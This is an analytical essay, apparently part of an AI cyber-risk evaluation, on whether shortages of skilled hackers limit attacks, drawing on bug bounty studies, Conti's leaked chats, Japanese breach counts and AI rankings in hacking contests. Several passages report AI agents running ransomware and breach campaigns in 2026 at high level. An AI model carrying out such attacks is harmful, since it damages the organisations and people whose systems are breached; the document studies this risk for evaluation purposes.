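The surveys bear more directly on defence. Defenders can use AI too, and if it relieved their shortage as much as it relieved attackers', neither side would necessarily gain an advantage. Lohn reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that there is no single answer to how AI affects the balance. The arguments for defenders include that they outnumber attackers and can observe their own networks, while those for attackers include that defence requires reliability and involves more bureaucracy.

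AI has saved defenders some work. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 63% of those using AI security tools reported a significant boost to productivity. The SANS Institute found that AI had reduced the time spent on manual analysis at 49% of organisations but had reduced headcount at only 16%. An understaffed organisation may use the saved time to do more work, so AI could be helping even where headcount has not fallen.

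Some of the time that AI saves is spent checking its output. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. Over the past year, 63% reported spending more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 65% reported spending more time deciding when to trust or act on its recommendations. Most (89%) said that AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. The survey did not measure whether the extra checking outweighed the time saved. AI had reduced stress for 48% of respondents and increased it for 32%, by their own account.

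When AI does eight hours of a ten-hour task, the expert spends only two hours on it, a fivefold gain. If checking the AI's work takes another hour and a half, the expert spends three and a half hours and the gain falls to 2.9 times. Attackers who don't need to stay hidden can often skip the checking and keep the full fivefold gain, because a wrong guess does them little harm. Defenders have more reason to check, because wrongly shutting down a hospital's network, for example, could do the same damage as an attack.

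In *AI multiplies attackers' expertise while defenders are still short on talent*, Kaplan (2026) argues that defenders still lack people who can judge which of a thousand machine-generated findings an attacker could really use. At 15 minutes each, a thousand findings would take 250 hours to check. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells the services of human security testers, so he benefits from this conclusion. He also cites an experiment in which the best AI system completed 16.1% of web attack tasks alone and 33% with more concrete guidance, and infers that human direction was the bottleneck. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved AISI's hardest cyber range without human help, which weakens that inference.

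Better models should also reduce the work of checking. An agent can test whether a flaw is real by trying to exploit it on a copy of the system, and most of ARTEMIS's findings in the university experiment were valid. After an agent confirms a flaw, somebody must still change the software, make sure that the change breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. AI can help with the first two steps, but an organisation may have to wait for its supplier's update or for a time when it can safely interrupt its services, and hiring more experts would not remove those delays either.

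The relief will also vary between defenders. As Lohn points out, smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people. Cheap AI could do work they could never afford, which would help with the budget problems that respondents to ISC2's surveys described. Smaller organisations also benefit from outside experts, because defenders can contract out some of the work and software companies fix flaws for all their customers. But an organisation with no security specialist may have nobody to notice when an AI tool is wrong.

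Over a longer period, AI could make experts scarcer by removing the jobs in which people learn. Among organisations that told the SANS Institute their security roles were changing, 32% had reduced the number of security analysts, a common first job. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) describes a report by an industry group, the AI Workforce Consortium, which found that senior roles in the G7 countries had grown by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. In the US, however, Coker reports an especially large drop in advertisements for security leaders. In ISC2's 2026 survey of professionals, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, while 53% believed it was creating new entry-level opportunities. If the number of junior jobs does fall, the effect on the supply of experts will take years to appear, since the roles SANS found hardest to fill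 require at least 15 years' experience.

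## Does higher pay bring more hacking skill?

Bug bounties come closer than workforce surveys to measuring how much more work skilled people would do for more money, because the surveys record only what employers say they lack. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its software, usually at published rates. People choose when to join and how many hours to work, and the company counts the valid reports. If it changes its rates, economists can compare the reports before and after. The work is also closer to an attacker's than most security jobs are, because an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

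However, bounty records show the number of flaws reported, not the hours worked. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and easy flaws run out, so people who double their hours may find fewer than twice as many. The elasticity of reports is therefore probably lower than the elasticity of effort. AI systems searching the same software would run out of easy flaws too, so a low elasticity supports the argument from scarcity only to the extent that it reflects people being unwilling or unable to do more work.

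### Pay and reports on HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) contains the first academic estimate of how strongly hackers respond to pay. The data come from HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations and was Ng's employer. They cover August 2014 to January 2020 and include more than 50,000 valid reports.

Companies that pay more may differ in other ways that affect how many reports they receive. Sridhar and Ng therefore used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for each program's age, industry, revenue, fame and speed in fixing flaws, and for the number of new programs joining HackerOne. In one version they also removed all fixed differences between programs, so the estimate came from changes within each program over time.

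Two of these factors could both affect the number of reports and be affected by it. Many reports at once slow repairs, so Sridhar and Ng used each program's repair speed from three months earlier. HackerOne's success may also attract new programs, so they predicted the number of new programs from recent news of data breaches. They made no such correction for pay, so their estimate of its effect depends on the controls alone.

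In Sridhar and Ng's main results, the number of valid reports a program receives each month rises by b × ln(bounty), where b is between 0.68 and 0.79. A 1% increase in the bounty therefore adds 0.007 to 0.008 reports a month. The median program received four a month, so its reports rise by just under 0.2%. Sridhar and Ng put the elasticity at the median between 0.1 and 0.2, and conclude that hackers work largely for experience, reputation or altruistic reasons.

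They also think this estimate is probably too low, because they could not control for how severe the flaws were. Severe flaws earn higher bounties and often take longer to find. A program whose easy flaws are gone may pay a lot per report and receive few reports, which makes high pay look ineffective. HackerOne's program managers offered another reason for caution. They think newcomers want exposure and barely respond to pay, while the best hackers have other opportunities and respond to it more.

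### Google's increase in July 2024

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, examined valuable flaws separately. Most of them work at Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for flaws in the least important systems unchanged. The study covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. It compares these with 367 bugs from two other Google programs that had kept their rates, because a trend affecting all of Google's programs should have appeared there too.

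Wang and colleagues divided the percentage change in bugs per month by the percentage change in the average payment per bug:

| Type of bug | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

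Severity describes how serious the attack is. High merit means that Google's reviewers considered the report exceptionally good. The tier depends on which system has the flaw, and the top tier covers systems where a flaw could have global impact. The monthly figures for the top tier are calculated from its share of all bugs.

The high elasticities come from very few bugs. Google received 28 high-merit reports and about 20 top-tier bugs in the six months after the increase. Top-tier bugs had arrived roughly once every three months before the increase, so one or two more in that earlier period would have changed the elasticity considerably. The interval for high-merit reports fits either a weak or a very strong response to pay. Only the top tier's interval lies entirely above 1.

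It is also uncertain how much of the change the higher rewards caused. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, which would be harder to explain by a gradual trend. They estimated a jump of 10 a month for all bugs, with an interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. For the top tier, the estimate was a jump of 2.3 a month, and a result at least this extreme would have about a 3% probability if there were no real jump. They consider this their closest evidence of a causal effect, but warn that other events could have contributed. The number of flaws available to find may also have changed.

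Google also started a separate bounty program for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have contributed to the increase. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, the increase in the total disappeared, though top-tier and high-merit bugs still increased. A large grant to a few top researchers in December may have hidden some of the effect of higher pay by drawing them away from the ordinary program.

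Average payment per bug is also an imperfect measure of pay, because it rises when people find better bugs as well as when rates go up. It rose by 76% even in the two programs that kept their rates the same. Some of the 177% rise in the main program's average payment therefore probably came from better bugs, in which case the estimate of 0.21 understates the response to pay.

### Reconciling the two studies

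The studies' estimates for bugs of all kinds are similar, with elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 on HackerOne and 0.21 at Google. The much higher figures apply to rare bugs that barely affect the total. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who report flaws they come across while using Google's products. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but more than that changes little. Professionals depend on the income and choose their targets accordingly. This matches what HackerOne's managers said about newcomers and the best hackers.

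The elasticity of 0.24 for high-severity bugs fits this explanation less well, because the average payment for them more than tripled. A possible reason is that severity is a poor measure of skill, since a serious flaw can be easy to find.

### One program and the whole market

After Google raised its rewards, people who had taken part before found more of the top-tier and high-merit bugs. The higher rewards did not bring in more new researchers, but a small group of newcomers were unusually productive in their first six months. Some effort evidently shifted within the program away from ordinary Google applications, whose share of all bugs fell from about 29% to 14%.

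None of the most productive newcomers had transferred from Google's other programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because of the higher pay, or left other companies' programs. The data cannot separate these explanations. If they left other companies' programs, those companies lost some of what Google gained.

The elasticity of 7.24 describes supply to a single program, and the elasticity for the whole market can be much lower. Suppose that bounty hunters work 1,000 hours a week, 50 of them for one company. The company doubles its pay and gets another 50 hours, of which 40 come from rivals and 10 are new to the market. Its own elasticity is 1. If every company doubled its pay, nobody would gain from switching. If each company still drew new hours at the same rate, 10 for every 50, the total would rise by 200 hours, giving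 an elasticity of 0.2.

The HackerOne estimate also compares individual programs, not whole markets. Market-level supply should respond less than either study suggests, at least until new people have had time to train. The difference depends on how much programs compete for the same people, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sridhar and Ng found that new programs had no statistically significant effect on reports to existing ones. They describe an earlier study by Maillart and colleagues that did find a reduction, but object that companies may have joined because existing programs were already getting many reports. HackerOne was also growing fast at the time, and had paid half of all its bounties in the most recent year. Sridhar and Ng warn that competition could become more noticeable if bounty companies exhaust the pool of researchers.

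### How far the estimates stretch

If the elasticity stayed constant at 0.15, doubling the number of reports would require pay about 100 times higher. That would raise HackerOne's median bounty from $367 to about $37,000. Neither study tested an increase close to that size. Google's top reward rose 3.2-fold and its average payment rose 2.8-fold.

An extrapolation this large is also very sensitive to the elasticity. To double the supply of hackers, pay would have to rise 32-fold if the elasticity were 0.2, but about 1,000-fold if it were 0.1. The result also depends on how the elasticity is calculated. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.21 is a ratio of percentage changes, and putting it into the constant-elasticity formula implies a 29-fold rise in pay. A constant-elasticity curve through Google's results has an elasticity of 0.31, which implies a tenfold rise. An evaluator can use these studies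 to estimate the effect of doubling or tripling pay in one program, but not the cost of doubling the world's supply of hackers.

### Training more experts

Over several years, higher pay could also lead more people to become experts. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) is about people who write exploits for zero-days, flaws that have no public fix, and often sell those exploits to governments. Their work is closer to an attacker's than bug bounty work is. RAND reports estimates of 300 to 3,000 people in the top tier of this work. At least ten times as many people find flaws but do not write working exploits. RAND considers their skill teachable, but says courses and books are not enough to make someone good at exploiting new flaws.

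RAND obtained the records of one group of exploit writers, which it called BUSBY. Three of the 21 researchers in its career data produced 45% of their exploits, so the number of people is a poor guide to how much such a group can do. Researchers with more than one recorded discovery or exploit averaged about 4.5 years between the first and the last. Some may have continued elsewhere, so their careers were probably longer.

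Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, said that hackers need at least two or three years to earn a top reputation. That gives a rough idea of how long it takes to become an expert, though reputation is not the same as skill. Suppose there are 90 experts who each work for 4.5 years, so 20 leave and 20 arrive every year. If higher pay doubles the number who start training, and training takes 2.5 years, there will still be 90 experts when the first additional trainees finish. The number will not reach 180 until seven years after the pay rise.

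Keeping existing experts would work faster. If higher pay persuaded each of them to stay for six years instead of 4.5, nobody would leave for the first year and a half, and the number of experts would rise to 120 in that time. The elasticity of supply therefore depends on the period an evaluator considers. Google's data cover only the six months after the increase, which is too short for many people to have learned the work from scratch.

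An attacker can also buy a finished exploit instead of hiring someone to write it. RAND concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, though special requirements could raise the price dramatically. This weakens the argument from scarcity, since few attackers need to hire an exploit writer. But RAND also found that most of an exploit's price reflects its value and the lack of supply, not the labour that went into it. If AI made exploits plentiful, their price could fall by more than the value of the labour saved.

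### What AI has done to bug bounties

Since 2025, AI has greatly increased the number of bug reports without the need for higher pay. At first, many of the additional reports were worthless. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a 334% increase over three weeks in reports waiting for review at Bugcrowd, another bounty company.

The free data-transfer program curl is the best-known case. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that its bug bounty had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning them, but they could open new accounts. Curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

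The reports then improved. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem. Curl was receiving more and better reports than before, almost all of which involved AI to some degree. Curl had already ended its bounty, so higher pay cannot explain the improvement. Better AI tools are a likely cause, although ending the bounty may also have discouraged people from sending poor reports for money.

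Bounty data from 2025 onwards therefore no longer measure the supply of human skill alone. They also do not yet show that AI has increased the supply of the rarest findings. In Google's main program, the total number of bugs kept growing up to September 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs became less frequent later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest such bugs may have become harder to find after researchers found so many in late 2024. The models available in 2026 are much stronger, so the pattern may have changed since.

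Bounty companies have also made it harder to take part. Oyama and colleagues list rules such as a limit of one report a day for newcomers, deposits that people lose if they send spam, and a requirement to show that an attack works. These rules deter some skilled people along with the spammers, but attackers don't have to follow them. In Oyama and colleagues' mathematical model, a large increase in the burden of taking part reduces the number of experts looking for severe flaws from about 26 to 9, and attackers then find more of the flaws first. The company running the bounty still gains if reviewing reports is expensive enough, but loses money if it is cheap.

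## Do too few skilled people limit attacks?

Even if skilled hackers are rare and slow to train, their number may not limit how many attacks take place. Attackers may instead run short of worthwhile targets or ways to collect money, or they may hold back for fear of arrest. If so, AI that makes skilled work easier to obtain will increase attacks less than it would if a shortage of skill were the main limit.

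### The case that attackers lack people

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone write that many companies are easy targets because they rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Even Equifax, a large credit agency with its own security staff, missed one old system when it installed an urgent update in 2017, and attackers used that system to steal the records of about 148 million Americans.

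Murphy and Stone give several reasons why most weakly defended companies have escaped serious attacks. Before AI, an attack needed human judgement at most steps, from choosing a target to moving between machines in its network, so each one took somebody's time. Trained attackers were also far fewer than vulnerable companies, partly because software companies pay well for the same skills. Crime attracts more of these people in countries without a large technology industry. Police have also traced and arrested attackers, sometimes while they were travelling abroad, and governments that tolerate hackers still press them not to cause diplomatic trouble.

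From this, Murphy and Stone conclude that the number of trained people very probably limited the number of attacks. They have no count of attackers, so they infer the limit from the many weak companies that nobody attacked. Those companies would also have escaped if attacking them was unprofitable, and they say in the same paper that attackers often lack a sufficient financial motive. Fear of arrest is a separate limit, because training more hackers would not make existing ones less likely to be arrested.

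### The Uber breach

Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes two criminals who hired a programmer in 2016 to write a script that tested leaked login details on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The script found more than 100,000 logins that opened private collections of code. The pair ranked the organisations they could now reach by website popularity and started with Uber, which came top. They had time to use only one other login before police arrested them for the Uber breach.

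Over 99.99% of the working logins therefore went unused. Sanabria concludes that there were too many easy targets and not enough attackers. The case shows what can happen when software does one step in bulk and people must do the rest. The script supplied far more working logins than two people could have followed up.

But the unused share is weak evidence of how much the shortage of people mattered. If the criminals had used a hundred times as many logins, 99.8% would still have gone unused. Several logins may have led to the same organisation, and many of the code collections may have held nothing worth stealing. The criminals' ranking suggests that they expected the best-known companies to be worth much more than the rest. When they lacked a skill, they hired someone who had it, and they stopped because of an arrest.

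### How Conti hired

Recruitment records give more direct evidence. Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. In 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 168,000 of the messages and traced Bitcoin payments.

Conti recruited through ordinary Russian-language job sites, specialised universities and criminal forums. It wanted programmers, system administrators, designers and business analysts as well as people who could break into networks. Some recruits did not know they were joining a criminal group. Recruiters gave them vague answers or told them the firm tested security for big clients. Staff wondered why their employer paid in cryptocurrency and never told them its name. The deception let Conti recruit people who might have refused an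 openly criminal job.

Murphy and Stone cite Conti's vacancies as a sign that the group would probably have carried out more attacks with more staff. Conti's low pay suggests otherwise, at least for technical staff. One manager's budget listed 81 people at a total of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. The 16 reverse engineers averaged about $1,460. For a 160-hour month, the overall average comes to about $11 an hour, compared with the $60 an hour used earlier for penetration testers. Lower local wages explain part of the difference. But Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in income to Conti and only $31.2 million in expenses, so it could have paid more if it had badly needed programmers.

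The people who broke into victims' networks earned much more. Conti leased its software to "affiliates", who chose the victims, attacked them and usually negotiated the ransom. Gray and colleagues found 17 ransom addresses whose money had been split by an exact percentage. Conti most often kept 20% and left the affiliate 80%. Its predecessor, Ryuk, had most often kept 35%. The samples are small, and the affiliates' share also had to cover their costs and the risk of arrest. Still, the split suggests that Conti had more trouble attracting capable intruders than programmers.

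In late 2021, Conti advertised openly for penetration testers on a criminal forum and listed Russian as a requirement. The number of skilled people worldwide would therefore greatly overstate how many Conti could have hired.

### Too few targets worth the effort

The earlier point that attackers choose targets where success is likely to pay comes from Herley (2012). Suppose attacking a small company takes 20 hours of skilled work and has a 5% chance of bringing in $20,000, for an expected income of $1,000. At $60 an hour the work costs $1,200, so nobody attacks the company. If AI does the same work at $20 an hour, the cost falls to $400 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

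Herley's explanation therefore also predicts more attacks when skilled work becomes cheap, and the elasticity of demand determines how many more. But it predicts different new victims than a shortage of skilled people does. If attackers could not find enough skilled people even at high pay, they must have left some lucrative targets alone, and AI would let them attack more companies like those they already attack. If the value of the targets limited attacks instead, the new victims would mostly be smaller or poorer, and the average income per attack would fall.

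AI has already made some attacks far cheaper than the one in this example. One AI-run campaign in autumn 2026 cost roughly $50 per successful breach, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). At that price, a target can be worth attacking even if the attacker expects to earn only $100.

### Turning access into money

An attacker who has broken in must still get paid. If negotiating and laundering the ransom cost another $700 in the example, AI would reduce the total cost from $1,900 to $1,100. That is still more than the expected income of $1,000, so the company would stay safe.

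*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews research on which parts of cybercrime are hard to expand. One study it describes traced the money from spam advertising and found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases. Spammers could replace their websites far more easily than those banks. Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. The accounts and computers needed to start an attack were cheap and plentiful, while ways of collecting money were scarce and slow to expand.

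If this is the main limit, making skill more widely available will lead to many more break-ins but little more criminal income. A gang that breaks into ten companies a month and can collect from at most twelve would earn only 20% more even if it could break into an unlimited number. The harm to victims could still grow a great deal. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but Murphy and Stone note that victims sent only about $250,000 to its payment address. Investigators attributed it to North Korea, whose motive remains unclear, so it may not have been a serious attempt to make money.

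AI agents can fail at this stage too. In one AI-run ransomware attack, the agent may have made up the payment address, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

However, the research on spam is a weak guide to ransomware, because ransomware victims pay in cryptocurrency, whereas spammers' customers paid through banks. Ransomware payments exceeded $600 million in 2021, according to an industry estimate that Gray and colleagues cite. AI could also take over some of the negotiating with victims.

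### Policing

If fear of arrest is the main limit on attacks, easier access to skill will add few attacks by people the police can reach. Most of the increase will come from attackers in countries that shelter them, or from people who believe AI will hide them.

Police pressure has disrupted recruitment only briefly. After a ransomware attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, three large criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. By the end of the month, the former leader of another ransomware group had opened a forum dedicated to ransomware, and recruiters kept advertising on messaging services. The US government later offered $10 million for information on Conti's members and, with the UK, sanctioned seven people connected to a related group.

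AI could also weaken this deterrent. Investigators often identify attackers by the code they reuse and the hours they work, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove many such clues. This may already be happening. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) cites analysts who say hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes them harder to identify. And if attacks double while the number of investigators stays the same, each attacker's risk of arrest may fall by up to half.

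Attackers might also hold back to avoid doing so much damage that governments have to respond. Murphy and Stone doubt that such restraint would last once AI is cheap. It requires attackers to cooperate, which becomes harder as their number grows, and to predict the damage they will do. The group blamed for the Colonial Pipeline attack said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

### Skill for rent

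A criminal who lacks a skill can often buy the work of someone who has it. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied a Russian criminal market that sold exploits for infecting large numbers of computers. It found strong evidence that trade in an exploit was related to the likelihood of real attacks using it. Exploits were also reaching the market sooner after the flaws became public. Ransomware groups lease out their software, and "access brokers" sell access to networks they have already broken into.

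One programmer's exploit can serve hundreds of buyers, so a few experts can supply many attackers. When experts can package their skills this way, AI may mainly lower the prices they can charge, and it would add few attacks by people who could already afford the service. Other work has to be done afresh inside each victim's network, so every new attack needs more of it. Conti's affiliates did this work and usually took most of the ransom, so cheap AI labour should increase the number of attacks most by doing this kind of work.

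### What happened in autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Johnson reports that, according to the NCSC, this let them attack faster and more persistently at low cost, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The tools offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

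We would expect more attacks of a familiar kind if a shortage of labour had been holding attackers back, but they fit Herley's explanation equally well, since lower costs make less lucrative targets worth attacking. They are weaker evidence that a shortage of the rarest experts limited attacks, because the attacks exploited known weaknesses that ordinary security practice would nearly always have prevented. If labour was the limit, what attackers lacked was probably the time of moderately skilled people.

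The NCSC did not say how large the rise in AI-assisted attacks was. The total number of attacks may not have risen, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

Evidence from the months before the rise suggests that attackers were not short of newly discovered flaws to exploit. By September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In early November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. This is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's statement three weeks later that attacks had been rising since September, unless the agency recognised the trend late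 or the increase was small compared with the number of flaws.

Japan has published actual counts. Companies there must report breaches of personal information to a government commission, and *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) gives its monthly figures. The figure for April to June below is the total of 2,094 reports, from *Double Trouble* (2026), minus the later months:

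| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reported breaches rose about fivefold between September and the first half of October. Volume uplift compares attempted attacks with and without AI. The rise doesn't measure that, because the commission counts breaches that companies discovered and reported, and attackers were already using AI in September. The commission's figures are also preliminary and leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

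### Why the counts cannot settle the cause

The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = attackers × attacks per attacker × share that succeed × share that victims discover and report × reports per successful attack

Cheaper skill can increase the first three factors, but each can also rise for other reasons. A war or a loss of lawful jobs may produce new attackers. Newly found flaws, or a more capable AI model at the same price, can make more attacks succeed. Because the factors multiply, a 39% rise in every factor would be enough to increase reports fivefold.

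The number of reported attacks can rise or fall with detection, even if the number of actual attacks stays the same. Japanese companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but they may discover it long after it happened. Publicity about AI attacks could have led more companies to check their systems in October. The NCSC says that current AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, so an AI-run attack may be more likely to be counted than a careful attack by a person.

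A single attack can also produce many reports, because companies share suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that counted fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer, then 52 in November. An attack on one provider, Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

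Criminal prices would help separate these causes. If AI has increased the supply of intrusion work, ransomware groups should be able to keep more than Conti's usual 20% of a ransom, because affiliates are easier to replace. Better detection by victims would not raise that share, but new flaws might, since they also make breaking in easier. An investigator would therefore need to check whether the additional attacks used new or old flaws. In the UK, the NCSC found only old ones.

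## What does a competition rank say about human equivalents?

Hacking competitions let evaluators compare an AI agent with hundreds or thousands of people on the same tasks, and a good rank is easy to turn into a claim about human equivalents. Petrov and Volkov, for example, concluded from a March 2025 contest that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans". The 90% describes teams that signed up for that contest. It doesn't show how many people have that level of skill or how many of them would accept a job, so it doesn't follow that one person in ten could do the agent's work or that an attacker could easily hire such people.

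### How the percentile moves with the field

Petrov and Volkov ran AI tracks at two contests for Palisade Research, a group that tests AI agents. They worked with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. One contest, AI vs. Humans, gave teams 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering. Palisade chose puzzles that agents could solve without contacting other machines. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20. Faster teams ranked higher when totals were equal. The highest-ranked agent, a startup's entry called CAI, finished 20th.

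A week later, CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, solved 20 of the 62 puzzles and finished 859th. About two-thirds of the 62 required interacting with other machines. Palisade had not designed its own agents for that, and the best of them finished 2,496th.

In the same month, Anthropic entered its Claude model in PicoCTF, a contest for high school students, where it came 297th. A percentile is the rank divided by the number of teams, so it depends on which teams the evaluator counts:

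| Contest | Entrant | Rank | Among all teams entered | Among teams that solved anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 20 | top 5% of 403 | top 13% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859 | top 11% of 8,129 | top 22% of 3,994 |
| PicoCTF | Claude | 297 | top 3% of 10,460 | top 5% of 6,533 |

Neither count is quite right, because the number of registered teams includes some that never started, and the number that solved something leaves out teams that tried and failed. In a later Hack The Box contest, 1,337 human-only teams registered, 958 attempted a puzzle and 441 solved at least one. A team that came 50th among them would be in the top 4% of teams that registered, the top 5% of those that attempted a puzzle, or the top 11% of those that solved one.

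The difficulty of the contest matters even more. Claude solved 32 of the 41 puzzles in PicoCTF, but none in PlaidCTF or the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, both of which attract some of the best players in the world. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. An evaluator could therefore have ranked Claude in the top 3% or tied with the bottom 70%, depending on which of two contests held within about a month of each other they chose.

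A rank can also change a great deal during a contest. In an invitation-only event run by Airbnb for about 180 technology company teams, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th. In AI vs. Humans, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th. Anthropic calculates that if Claude had started on time, it would have come 22nd with the same number of puzzles solved.

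An agent can also improve while its percentile barely changes. In 2025, Claude came sixth of nine teams in a regional round of a US student contest in network defence. A team of up to 32 Anthropic agents came seventh of 11 in the national final in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). These ranks are the top 67% and the top 64%, but the four teams that finished behind the agents in 2026 were all regional champions.

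The scores from 2025 are now a poor guide to what AI can do, because newer models have beaten even AISI's hardest cyber range. But a competition rank is still hard to interpret, however strong the model is.

### From a rank to a number of people

The number of teams that finished ahead of an agent is more useful than its percentile, because it sets a minimum on how many such teams exist. In Cyber Apocalypse, 858 entries beat CAI. Teams had 2.3 players on average, so that is about 1,900 people, if the better teams were of ordinary size. Not all of them could have matched CAI alone, since a team shares out its puzzles. To get from this minimum to the number an attacker could hire, an evaluator would need two more figures:

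people available = people ahead of the agent / share of equally skilled people who entered × share who would take the job

Suppose that one in ten people with enough skill entered the contest, and that one in a hundred would take the job. Then 19,000 people would have the skill and 190 would be available. If instead half of them entered and one in 10,000 would take the job, 3,800 would have the skill and probably none would be available. Both cases are consistent with the same rank, because the contest counts only the 1,900 skilled people who entered.

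The share of players who would take the job depends on the buyer, and may be small even if the buyer is lawful. People enter contests to learn, compete or win prizes, and someone who spends a weekend on puzzles may not want months of paid work. Many skilled professionals never enter contests, so even a complete list of players would omit them.

Self-selection affects the AI side too. Palisade invited nine hacking-agent startups to the AI vs. Humans competition and none accepted, so the strongest commercial agents may have been missing. CAI's makers approached Palisade themselves. Effort also varied widely among entrants. CAI's makers had spent about 500 hours developing their agent, while an individual who spent 17 hours adapting existing tools solved the same number of puzzles and came 33rd.

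### Students and finalists

A competition rank can mislead without a description of the competitors. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran agents on the same 17 new puzzles as the players in a 24-hour university contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and its AI usage cost $96.32. Of the 41 players who took part in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. An agent that beats most of them could be replacing skills that are fairly easy to find.

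The second-place rank is also the best of 12 results. Tang and colleagues combined four agent designs with three models, and the weakest combination scored 300 points on the same puzzles. Picking the best of 12 after the contest gives a higher rank than choosing one beforehand, as a contest entrant must.

At Codegate in Seoul, an agent ranked much lower, but against a much stronger field. The Korea Times (2026) reports that more than 3,300 people from 88 countries competed. The rules on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, gave 19 places in the main final to teams from the qualifying round and one to the previous year's winner. The organisers invited an agent built with KAIST, a South Korean university, and it came 18th, according to *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026). Finishing near the bottom of such a final may require a rarer skill than coming second among students. Because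 the agent entered by invitation, it has no rank in the much larger qualifying round.

The finalists also used AI. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that how teams combined several AI models helped decide the winner. The agent's rank therefore compares it with experts using AI, and understates how well it would have done against the same experts without AI.

### AI-assisted teams

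Hack The Box has published the largest comparison of teams with and without AI. In its NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, teams had 72 hours to solve 36 puzzles. The AI-assisted teams ran agents under human supervision, so their results reflect the combined performance of people and AI. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, these teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. The ratio was 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%.

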